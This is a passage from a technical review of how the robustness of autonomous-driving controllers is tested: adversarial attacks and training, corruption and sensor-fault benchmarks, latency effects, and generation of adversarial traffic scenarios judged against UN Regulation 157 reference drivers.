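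Trying an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though most of the defences' developers had already tried adaptive tests. They had to tailor the attack to each defence.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacks against itself:

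$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta_i$ that most increases the error $L$ on example $i$, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, were early to apply adversarial training to whole driving models. They used two models, UniAD and VAD, and added noise to the camera images and to the signals between the parts of each model.

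On recorded data, the results for UniAD look good. The training cut its path error under AutoAttack, the strongest of the standard attacks, from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, but raised its error without an attack from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. VAD's error under AutoAttack fell only from 1.35 to 1.24 metres, while its error without an attack rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres.

The VAD figures also fail a simple check, that an attack should not reduce the model's error. Under one of the white-box attacks, the defended model had an error of 0.89 metres, less than with no attack. The attacks ran for only 5 steps, whereas Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers to need up to 100 or 1,000. The size of the attack is also uncertain, because its limit of 0.2 equals 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 12/255 if the software first divides them by their standard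 deviation, as many image networks require.

The team designed three adaptive attacks that inject noise into every part of the model. Against the most damaging one, the training lowered UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%. That implies a remaining error of about 2.5 metres, well above the 1.78 metres under AutoAttack. The standard attacks therefore made the defended model look safer than it was.

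None of the adaptive attacks ran in closed loop. For the CARLA test, the team computed one fixed noise pattern in advance, without access to the model's gradients, and added it to every image. The pattern lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, and the defended model scored 38.9. Repeated runs of a single model can differ by more than that, so the attack was too weak to test the defence. VAD's score fell further, from 37.7 to 25.6. The defended VAD's score is 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in its text, so the defence recovered either most of the loss or almost none of it.

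Later defences have not solved this problem. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues, whose blur and interference attacks made two CARLA agents fail, trained a detector to recognise attacked images. It classified all 4,450 test images correctly, but the test contained the same three types of attack as the training data, and none of the attackers knew about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would need extremely precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is reasonable for two of their attacks, but the third changes the digital image directly and needs no such signals.

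The perfect score also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms in normal driving, because only 1,780 of the images were unaltered. Zero errors in 1,780 independent images is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, which at 20 images per second would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds.

*ReasonBreak* proposes a simpler defence for models that reason in words, which is to clean up corrupted text before it reaches the model. This substantially reduced the attacks' success, but *ReasonBreak* acknowledges that the defence does not address adaptive attacks. CARRL faced a harder test than either, because its attacker used the defended policy's own parameters in closed loop. But the test attack was the same type as the training attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can become specialised against the attack it was trained on.

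### Curves instead of single points

A tester who picks one value of $\varepsilon$ also picks, perhaps unknowingly, which controller looks best. In the CARRL experiment, SAC had far fewer collisions than PPO at 0.03 but the same number at 0.05. FNI never crashed without an attack, yet it crashed more often than DARRL at every attack strength. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends a curve that shows how performance falls as the permitted change grows, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also do for image classifiers. For a driving test with $N$ routes, the equivalent is

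$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{fail}_r(\delta),$$

where $\text{fail}_r(\delta)$ is 1 if the car fails on route $r$ under the change $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. A tester can draw similar curves for the number of attacked frames or the duration.

Testers should plot results at increasing attack limits until the controller fails almost everywhere. If it never does, the attack is probably broken, because a large enough change can erase the image completely. A slow decline in performance is also suspect, because the attack may be too weak. In *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, accuracy fell only from 76% to 59% as the limit rose from 2/255 to 20/255, but the attacker did not know about the defence. *DRIFT* treats these figures as an upper bound on robustness.

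$F(\varepsilon)$ can never fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger limit still permits every change allowed under a smaller one. If the measured curve falls, either the attack has missed changes that work or the result is noise. Sahu and colleagues write that their ghost-object attack became more effective with a larger limit, but this holds in three of their six comparisons. In two others the limit made no difference, and in one the attack was less effective under the larger limit. In that comparison, with every fourth frame attacked, TransFuser scored 1.1 under the smaller limit and 21.6 under the larger one. Each score appears to come from a single run, so chance could explain the reversal, and the comparison can't show how attack strength affects driving.

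### Random controls and repeated runs

A controller that fails under an optimised attack may be unable to cope with unfamiliar images in general. To check this, the tester should also apply random changes of the same size. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which concerns robot arms, adversarial training cut failures by 34.2% under optimised patches and by 21.5% under patches of random noise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a general tolerance of strange objects in view.

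For driving, the random-noise baseline has to match the attack in persistence as well as size. Noise redrawn every frame tends to cancel out, as the steering example shows, while an optimised attack can push in the same direction for seconds. A fair comparison therefore includes a random pattern that stays fixed from frame to frame. The random attack in *Less is More* is a different kind of baseline, because it chose its target actions at random but still optimised the input changes to provoke them. It shows the value of a good goal and good timing, but not how the policy copes with plain noise.

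Random tests cannot replace optimised ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

Closed-loop results also need repeated runs. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that its competing attacks ranked differently in CARLA than on recorded data, and attributes this to the instability of the simulation. To reliably distinguish a crash rate of 20% from one of 30%, a tester needs about 290 independent runs for each. If training involves randomness, the tester should also train several networks. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the standard deviation of DARRL's collision rate across training runs was 24 percentage points, so testing a single trained network could have made the method look either decent or very poor.

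When testers try several attacks, they can count a route as failed if any attack within the budget makes the car fail, since a real attacker would choose the one that works. This rule can overstate the effect of the attacks. If the car has a 5% chance of crashing on a route without any attack, at least one of 20 runs with harmless attacks will end in a crash 64% of the time. Testers can correct for this by giving the random control the same 20 attempts, or by rerunning each successful attack with new random traffic and counting only those that keep working.

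## What do bad weather, sensor faults and delays reveal?

Fog, a dirty lens and a slow computer occur without an attacker, so a tester can estimate how likely the controller is to fail, given how often these conditions occur in real driving. But the estimate is meaningful only if the simulated condition corresponds to a real one.

### How a corruption test works

A corruption benchmark is a list of transformations, each with several severity levels, usually five. In every time step, the software applies one of them to the sensor data before the controller receives it:

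$$x'_t = T_k(x_t, s),$$

where $k$ is the type of corruption and $s$ its severity. For Gaussian noise, $T_k$ adds a random number to every pixel value, and $s$ sets how widely those numbers spread. For lidar, $T_k$ can delete or displace measured points. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) traces the method back to ImageNet-C, a set of image corruptions, to which later benchmarks added damaged cameras, lost frames and corrupted lidar data.

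*RobustE2E* (2024) tested UniAD and ST-P3, an older camera-based model, on recorded nuScenes drives with 17 corruptions in four categories, each at five severities. Weather damaged UniAD's plans most, while noise did the most harm to ST-P3, raising its path error by 2.48 metres, more than twice as much as the other three categories together. Digital distortions such as image compression did the least harm to both models. Because six of the 17 corruptions are digital, averaging over all 17 makes a model look more robust than giving each category equal weight.

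Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 types of image change in earlier research and dropped six that could make an image useless even to a human driver, such as turning it upside down. They tested a network that labels the pixels of road images and a small network that steers and sets the speed in a simulator. Every category of change exposed failures, both in the networks' outputs and in the simulated driving. Retraining with common corruptions improved performance in unfamiliar environments, so these tests can be useful even when the corruptions look artificial.

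### What "severity 5" means

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their severity levels by eye. They strengthened each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 5 is therefore the strongest corruption at which a person can still understand the scene, which may be far from the limit for a network.

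The same level can also do very different amounts of damage. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, report these path errors on nuScenes at severity 5:

| Model | No corruption | Brightness | Fog | Snow | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 0.98 m | 1.03 m | 1.18 m | 1.38 m |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 4.06 m | 5.77 m | 7.69 m | 5.29 m |

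Fog raised UniAD's error by 10% and ST-P3's by 76%. Noise was worse than snow for UniAD, and the reverse was true for ST-P3.

Image faults that remove the same number of pixels can affect a driving controller differently. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) removed 44% of the pixels either by cropping the edges of the image or by lowering its resolution. Cropping shifted the planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution did. A car approaching from the side may be cut out of a cropped image but may still be visible in a coarse one.

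Physical units would give the levels a meaning. Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility $V$, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. At distance $d$, the share that remains is

$$c(d) = 0.05^{\,d/V} \approx e^{-3d/V}.$$

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a car 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a car 40 metres away keeps 9%. A filter that fades the whole image equally cannot reproduce this difference. A simulator can, because it knows the distance to every object and can calculate the loss of contrast for each pixel. Testers can then use weather records to find how often drivers meet fog that thick, which they cannot do for a setting such as "severity 4". They could also match simulated noise to measurements from the car's own camera at known light levels.

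Fang and colleagues give errors in the car's measured position and heading in physical units, so an engineer can compare them with the accuracy of a real positioning system. They combined these errors with motion blur and tested five levels, from 0.2 metres and 0.5° at level 1 to 4 metres and 10° at level 5. UniAD's path error at the five levels was 1.62, 1.85, 1.68, 2.30 and 4.05 metres, so it did not rise steadily.

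Testers can also change the simulated scene instead of the finished image. Mallak and Maalouf varied the season, weather, time of day, type of area and mix of road users in closed loop, changing up to three at once. Such combinations matter because a controller may handle rain and darkness separately but fail on a rainy night.

### From damaged images to crashes

*RobustE2E* ran none of its 17 corruptions in closed loop. Its CARLA test instead added a precomputed, optimised noise pattern to the camera images, which cut ST-P3's average driving score over six runs from 88.2 to 29.5. This test cannot show that a complete driving system amplifies the weaknesses of its network, as *RobustE2E* concludes, because it included no random pattern of the same size for comparison. The stop-sign tests also count against that conclusion, because the rest of the car often limited the effect of the network's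 error.

Random noise can cause crashes without being optimised to do so. Fang and colleagues tested five models on ten Bench2Drive routes, first with clean images and then with Gaussian noise at severity 5.

| Model | Driving score, clean → noise | Success rate, clean → noise | Routes with a collision, clean → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 → 68.6 | 70% → 40% | 2 → 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 → 40.6 | 60% → 10% | 2 → 8 |
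| TransFuser++ | 73.4 → 50.0 | 40% → 20% | 3 → 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 → 38.7 | 30% → 30% | 5 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 → 52.1 | 20% → 20% | 6 → 7 |

Under heavy image noise, the number of routes with a collision rose from 18 to 33 out of 50 across the five models, probably because noise at this level removes information from every image.

TCP-traj moved from last place to second because its score hardly changed. It already crashed on six of the ten routes with clean images, so its score had less room to fall than the others. Ranking controllers by their drop in score would make TCP-traj the most robust of the five, although SimLingo drove better with noise than TCP-traj did without it. With only ten routes, SparseDriveV2's increase in collisions is the only one clearly larger than chance would produce (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02).

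The experiment was meant to test a repair method that adjusts a tiny share of a model's parameters during the drive, partly by comparing the car's actual path with an earlier plan. With noise, the method raised the five driving scores by 4 to 9 points. These gains are probably overstated, because where the team tried several configurations, it reported only the best score. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation (56.0) than with clean images, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

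Gaussian noise this strong is rare on a working camera, but more natural disturbances can be just as harmful. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a model that completed all its runs in normal conditions failed every run with mud or sun glare.

### Missing views

Losing cameras can look almost harmless in tests on recorded data. When Zhang and colleagues gave BridgeAD only its front camera, its path error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 0.22%.

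Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on a full-size electric van, blacking out the two side views of LTF, which normally uses three cameras. While a person drove, LTF's plans were a median of 0.77 metres from the path the van took. When LTF drove, the van left its lane on both trips, although it had completed all five trips on the same route with all three views.

They also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA. They took two of the faults, blacked-out rectangles and frozen images, from Bench2Drive-Robust, a May 2026 benchmark for faults that controllers may encounter after deployment. They added a narrower view and a deadline for each plan.

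| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Black rectangle on every camera, severity 50 | Models that only look forward collided on 30 percentage points more routes; six-camera models did no worse |
| Black rectangle on every camera, severity 80 | Every model failed |
| View cropped to 60% of its width and height | Routes with a collision rose from 7% to 40% for TCP and from 0% to 20% for SimLingo; ORION completed 77% of the route instead of 97% |
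| Camera image frozen for up to 1 or 3 seconds at a time | Collisions stayed near their normal level |
| Plan required within 0.5 seconds, otherwise the last command continues | SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes; ORION never left the start |

TCP and SimLingo completed about as much of each route with the cropped view as without it, so route completion alone would not have shown the increase in collisions. Across both models, the percentages correspond to an increase from 1 to 9 collisions in 30 runs, which is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.01$ if the runs are independent).

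### How far a car travels on an old image

A delay makes the controller act on an intact but out-of-date image. CARLA benchmarks normally pause the simulated world while the controller computes, so slow computation doesn't lower its score. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.9 for a model that needs 19.2 milliseconds per decision and 73.9 for Hydra-NeXt, which needs 528.3 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 26 centimetres before the faster model can respond to an image and 7 metres before Hydra-NeXt can.

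A delay $\tau$ adds $v\tau$ to the stopping distance of a car at speed $v$. At 30 mph, a hard stop takes 15 metres with no delay, 22 metres with a delay of 0.53 seconds, and 35 metres with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

The information a controller acts on also gets older than the delay $\tau$ until a plan arrives. If the controller computes its plans one after another, each plan is based on an image that is $\tau$ old when the plan arrives and $2\tau$ old when the next plan replaces it, so the average age is $1.5\tau$.

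The harm also depends on whether the car follows a planned path or holds a steering angle while it waits. If the car knows its current position, it can keep steering along a planned path even when the image used to plan it is a second old. But if a car leaves a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 5 m/s and holds its steering angle for one second too long, it will point 14° away from the road and be 0.6 metres off its path. This difference may explain why frozen images did little harm in Huang and colleagues' simulation while late commands caused crashes. In the frozen-image test, the models kept replanning with up-to-date speed and position.

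### A van with a 1.2-second deadline

Huang and colleagues also measured delay on the van. They required each plan to be ready within 1.2 seconds of the camera reading its newest image. Published figures usually cover only the network's computation. LTF computes a plan in 0.069 seconds in the laboratory, but its total delay on the van was 0.81 seconds. Other software on the van's computer slowed the networks further. With all of it running, WAM-Flow's median computing time was 2.66 seconds, compared with 0.78 seconds in the laboratory on the same model of graphics card.

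DriveVA had the highest *NAVSIM* score of the candidates (91.2, against 84.1 for LTF). Its computation took 1.03 seconds, but its median total delay was 1.50 seconds, and it missed the deadline on every plan. Its active plans were based on images with a median age of 2.26 seconds, close to the 2.25 seconds that the $1.5\tau$ rule gives. At 4 m/s, the speed limit in the main test, the van travels about 9 metres in that time.

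The test route was 143 metres long and included a right turn. DriveVA and ReCogDrive, the two candidates that missed the deadline, completed none of their ten trips. The three that met it completed 14 of 15. Huang and colleagues point out that the deadline correctly separated the candidates that could complete the route from those that could not.

But that does not show that delay caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds. In an earlier test at walking pace, the safety driver had to take over from DriveVA seven times, and an assessor who did not know which control method was in use blamed only one takeover on outdated commands.

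A better experiment is to slow down a controller that is known to work. When the team delayed LTF's plans by an extra second, the plans were based on images 2.34 seconds old, slightly older than DriveVA's, and LTF still completed all three trips. With two extra seconds, it failed both of its trips. LTF's limit on this route is therefore between one and two seconds of added delay, and DriveVA probably had other problems as well. The limit would be much shorter at higher speed, because a car at 30 mph covers 9.4 metres in 0.7 seconds, while the van takes 2.34 seconds at 4 m/s.

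### Language models driving a Toyota Corolla

General-purpose AI models can take much longer to choose an action. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them drove a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The model requests camera images, then sets a steering level, a speed from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car carries out that command while the model generates the next one, and brakes if the duration ends before the next command arrives.

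Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation:

| Model | Best progress along the course |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (second attempt) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% (third attempt) |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% (second attempt) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

Astra reached the finish zone after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, averaging about 0.45 m/s. This is below the lowest speed it could choose, so the car must have stood still part of the time. Driving slowly and stopping are sensible ways to cope with delay because they limit how far the car travels on an old image, but they are not an option in traffic.

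How the software handled delay also affected the test. In an earlier version, the models drew a path for the car to follow. In one trial the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. The team switched to simple commands and told the models how old each image was. A controller can therefore fail a delay test because of the software that connects it to the car.

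Ramabadran and colleagues attribute failures partly to outdated images and partly to models that misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. They did not repeat the course with a car that waits for each decision, so the results don't show how much delay contributed to the failures. Each model also ran in its own vendor's software, which adds its own delay.

### Does robustness to corruptions predict robustness to attacks?

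A simplified calculation shows why it need not. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the change in steering is roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the controller's sensitivity to the $i$-th value in the image. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attack with limit $\varepsilon$ then have these effects:

$$\text{typical effect of noise: } \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad \text{largest effect of an attack: } \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

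Suppose controller A depends equally on all 4.3 million values in a 1600 × 900 image, controller B depends equally on only 10,000 of them, and noise affects both controllers equally. With $\varepsilon = \sigma$, the attack shifts A's steering about 2,080 times as far as the noise does, but B's only 100 times as far. The two controllers would get the same result in a noise test, although A is about 20 times as sensitive to the attack. Real networks do not respond this simply to large changes, but the example shows that a noise test alone cannot establish how sensitive a controller is to attack.

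A deliberate attack can lower a controller's score far more than random noise does. On *NAVSIM*, DiffusionDrive scores about 88 with clean images, and Fang and colleagues' figures imply about 78 under the heaviest Gaussian noise. The Derail attack cut its score from 91 to 37.

A controller that withstands attacks can still fail in bad weather, because thick fog can change pixel values by far more than an attack budget of 8/255 allows.

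Tests with bad weather, sensor faults and delays can reveal failures that happen without an attacker, and with calibrated severity levels the tester can estimate how often they occur. A successful optimised attack shows that a harmful change exists within the attack's budget, but that change might never arise by chance.

Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks may still be correlated, since a better controller could do better on both tests. *RobustE2E* tested both on the same models, but it used only two, which would rank in the same order half the time by chance. A convincing study would run both kinds of test in closed loop on many separately trained controllers. Even with 20 controllers, a correlation below about 0.44 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

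## Which traffic scenarios are dangerous but still fair to the controller?

A controller with clean sensors and an unaltered network can still crash if another driver behaves badly enough. Testers look for such crashes with adversarial traffic, which consists of simulated road users whose behaviour an algorithm chooses to make the controller fail. Some of these crashes are unavoidable. If two cars approach each other at 15 m/s each and one swerves into the other's path when they are 10 metres apart, they collide a third of a second later whatever the other car does. An algorithm free to do this could crash every controller in every run, so a collision count alone is poor evidence about the controller.

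A useful scenario must be critical, meaning it brings the tested car close to a collision; realistic, meaning the other road users move as people might; and solvable, meaning some competent driving policy could avoid the failure. These requirements conflict. A more aggressive attacker leaves the tested car fewer ways to avoid a crash, and traffic that closely follows recorded driving rarely causes one, because recordings contain very few crashes.

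### Finding a crash, then a way out

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, addressed all three requirements with a method called STRIVE:

1. A neural network learns from nuScenes recordings how vehicles move in traffic. It represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers and estimates how likely that movement is.
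2. STRIVE takes a recorded scene and adjusts these numbers until a vehicle hits the tested car.
3. A second search keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and looks for a path on which the tested car would have avoided the crash.
4. If this search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

Step 2 minimises a sum of four terms,

$$L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{prior}} + L_{\text{init}} + L_{\text{coll}}.$$

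The first term in STRIVE's objective falls as a vehicle gets closer to the tested car. The others rise if the traffic moves in unlikely ways, departs from the recording, or collides with other traffic or leaves the road. For the vehicle most likely to hit the tested car, STRIVE almost switches off the penalties for unlikely motion and for departing from the recording, so the attacker is the vehicle least constrained to behave realistically. Rempe and colleagues found this necessary because their training data contained no collisions, so a strict penalty on unlikely motion made crashes hard to produce.

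STRIVE was tested on a recorded human drive, which cannot react, and on a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of other vehicles. Neither is a learned controller. STRIVE made the replayed car crash in 43.7% of scenes and found a way to avoid 82.4% of those crashes. The rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before STRIVE altered them. STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of the planner's crashes. The tests used fewer than 500 of 1,200 scenes, selected beforehand as likely to produce a useful collision, so the crash rates would be lower on ordinary scenes.

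To check realism, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method that directly optimises one car's acceleration. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attacker accelerated or braked about half as hard on average (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). STRIVE's crashes were also more often solvable (83.5% against 73.4%).

Searching for a collision-free path can make a scenario look fairer than it is, because the search uses the other car's future movements. The path it finds may start steering away before the other car has done anything unusual, while a real driver has to notice the danger first. The search can also miss a path that exists, so a fair scenario may be judged unfair.

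### States from which the car can still be safe

Another approach is to limit the attacker while the scenario is running. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, did this with the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which the tested car can still stay safe if it drives as well as possible from then on. Let $h(s)$ be $-1$ if every other vehicle is farther away than a small safety distance and a positive number otherwise. Then

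$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad \text{largest feasible region} = \{\, s : V^*(s) \le 0 \,\}.$$

The maximum is the value at the worst moment of the drive that starts in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The minimum over policies is this value for the best policy. If $V^*(s)$ is positive, even the best policy comes too close to another vehicle at some point.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s, cannot steer around it and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs $10^2/12 \approx 8.3$ metres to stop. Ignoring the safety distance, the feasible region contains every state at this speed with a gap of more than 8.3 metres, so an attacker limited to this region may block the lane 9 metres ahead but not 8. This is still harsh, because a controller that takes 0.35 seconds to respond travels 3.5 metres before it brakes. It needs 11.8 metres in total, so it cannot stop within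 9 metres even though the scenario is solvable in principle.

In real traffic the region is too complicated to calculate exactly, so FREA trains a network to estimate it from safe and unsafe recorded drives. The attacker is a reinforcement-learning policy that controls vehicles near the tested car in CARLA. Its objective is to reach a point where the two paths may conflict, but only while the tested car is inside the estimated region. Once the car is outside, the objective is to bring it back.

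The main experiment used Expert, a rule-based CARLA driver with access to the true state of the simulation. The infeasible ratio in the table measures how often Expert was outside the region.

| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
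| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA caused far fewer collisions than the unlimited attacker but still produced more near misses than CARLA's ordinary traffic. It is less clear whether the feasible region explains this. In Town05, collisions fell by 87% while the infeasible ratio fell by only 13%. Expert was also outside the region much more often than it crashed. This may be partly because the region is defined to exclude close passes as well as contact, but the estimate of the region may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate changes with the training settings, and they attribute this mainly to a shortage of data.

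The feasible region also doesn't limit how strangely the attacker can behave. FREA's attacking vehicles tend to break traffic rules, and the experiment doesn't measure how closely they resemble human drivers.

### Choosing among likely movements

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) uses a feasible region and a model of human driving to choose the attacking car's movements. Twice a second, the model estimates the probability of each of 3,969 possible movements, which are combinations of acceleration and turning rate. SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely. Among those that leave the tested car inside its estimated feasible region, it picks the one that brings the two cars closest together. If none of the 20 leaves the tested car inside that region, it picks the least harmful.

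Cui and colleagues ran each scenario twice. First the tested car replayed its recorded human drive, and they counted collisions. Then DiffusionPlanner, a learned planner that reacts to traffic, drove the car, and they counted how often it avoided a crash. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic. The last column is the product of the first two. If the solution rate covers only scenes that had produced a crash, as it does for STRIVE, this product is the share of scenes that were both dangerous and solved.

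| Generator | Collisions with the replayed car | Solved by DiffusionPlanner | Dangerous and solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 30% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 37% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 34% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 39% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 66% |

ADV-BMT generates the most collisions but the fewest usable scenarios. Removing SaFeR's feasibility limit raised its collision rate to 82.7% but lowered its solution rate to 52.7%. On 1,000 nuPlan scenes, SaFeR had a collision rate of 75.7% and a solution rate of 80.1%, again the highest solution rate of the five generators.

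The balance between danger and realism depends on how many movements SaFeR keeps. Cui and colleagues measure realism by how far the distribution of the attacker's speeds diverges from that of recorded speeds, where 0 means that the two are identical.

| Movements kept | Collisions | Solved | Divergence in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
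| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

The attacker is realistic but mostly harmless with 10 movements. Increasing the number from 20 to 50 makes it barely more dangerous and makes its speeds much less humanlike.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for a learned controller. The 76.1% shows only that the attacker gets in the way of a replayed car, which cannot brake. FREA's collision rate was 5% in its own CARLA test, where Expert could react, and 53.6% here. DiffusionPlanner does react, but it is used to decide whether a scenario is solvable. When it crashes, the scenario counts as unsolvable and lowers the generator's score, although a better planner might have escaped.

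### What regulators count as an avoidable crash

Regulators face the same problem, because they cannot demand that a car avoid every crash. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It forbids them to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it gives a formula for the case where a slower car cuts in. The system must avoid the crash if

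$$TTC > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35.$$

$TTC$ (time to collision) is the gap between the cars divided by $v_{\text{rel}}$, the difference in their speeds. It is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, and the other car must hold its speed. Multiplying the required $TTC$, $v_{\text{rel}}/12 + 0.35$, by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the required gap, $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12 + 0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}$. The first term is the distance the cars close while the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second is the distance they close in the 0.35 seconds before braking starts. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns this formula into a simulated driver that starts braking after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

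Suppose the automated car travels at 30 m/s and another car cuts in at 20 m/s. The speed difference is 10 m/s, so the required gap is $8.3 + 3.5 = 11.8$ metres.

If the gap is 15 metres, the crash is avoidable. The cars close 3.5 metres before braking and 8.3 metres during it, which leaves 3.2 metres between them. If the gap is 10 metres, only 6.5 metres remain when braking starts, and the cars collide at $\sqrt{10^2 - 12 \times 6.5} \approx 4.7$ m/s. Under the formula, the system does not have to avoid this crash.

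An annex to the regulation also describes two simulated drivers that testers can use to judge whether a "competent and careful" human would have avoided a crash. One notices a cut-in when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 1.9 metres wide and drifts sideways at 1 m/s out of a lane 3.5 metres wide, this driver starts braking 0.43 seconds after the formula's timing begins. It needs a gap of about 13.7 metres to avoid a crash. At 12 metres it would crash, but the formula still requires the system to avoid the collision.

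Human reaction times also vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) models drivers whose reaction times average 0.92 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds, and who brake at up to 6 m/s². At a gap of 15 metres, a driver has 0.67 seconds to start braking after the other car enters the lane. About 18% of drivers would react in time if they first noticed the car as it entered the lane. About 94% would if they noticed it drifting 0.72 seconds earlier. Whether the crash counts as avoidable therefore depends as much on when the danger becomes visible as on how hard the car can brake.

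The reference driver sets a minimum standard. Under the United Nations rules, an automated system is expected to be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not, and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

### Two judges, two verdicts on STRIVE

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, judged generated crashes by replacing the tested controller with a reference driver, keeping the attacker's path fixed, and checking whether the crash still happened. Their main reference driver was the regulation's other simulated driver, which anticipates danger. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s².

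The reference driver could have avoided only 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes, whereas Rempe and colleagues found a way to avoid more than 80%. The two figures come from different planners and different definitions of "avoidable". STRIVE's search for a way to avoid the crash can include steering and uses the attacker's future motion. The reference driver has to react, and it can only brake along the path that the tested car originally took. Head-on collisions were the most common type that STRIVE generated, and braking alone rarely prevents one. The regulation's reference drivers cover three motorway situations in which all the vehicles travel in the same direction. The 7.3% is therefore weak evidence that STRIVE's scenarios are unfair.

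Xiao and colleagues' complaint about realism is more serious. In their test, STRIVE's attackers exceeded physical limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how fast acceleration changes) in 36% of time steps.

In tests of a learned planner with the CARS generator, the reference driver could have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, and the attackers broke the physical limits in 0.04% of time steps. With two other reference drivers, the avoidable share was 79.7% and 97.1%. All three drivers could have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and all three would have crashed in only 2.2%. Reporting the results for all three is more informative than choosing one driver, because it separates the clear failures from those that depend on which reference driver is used.

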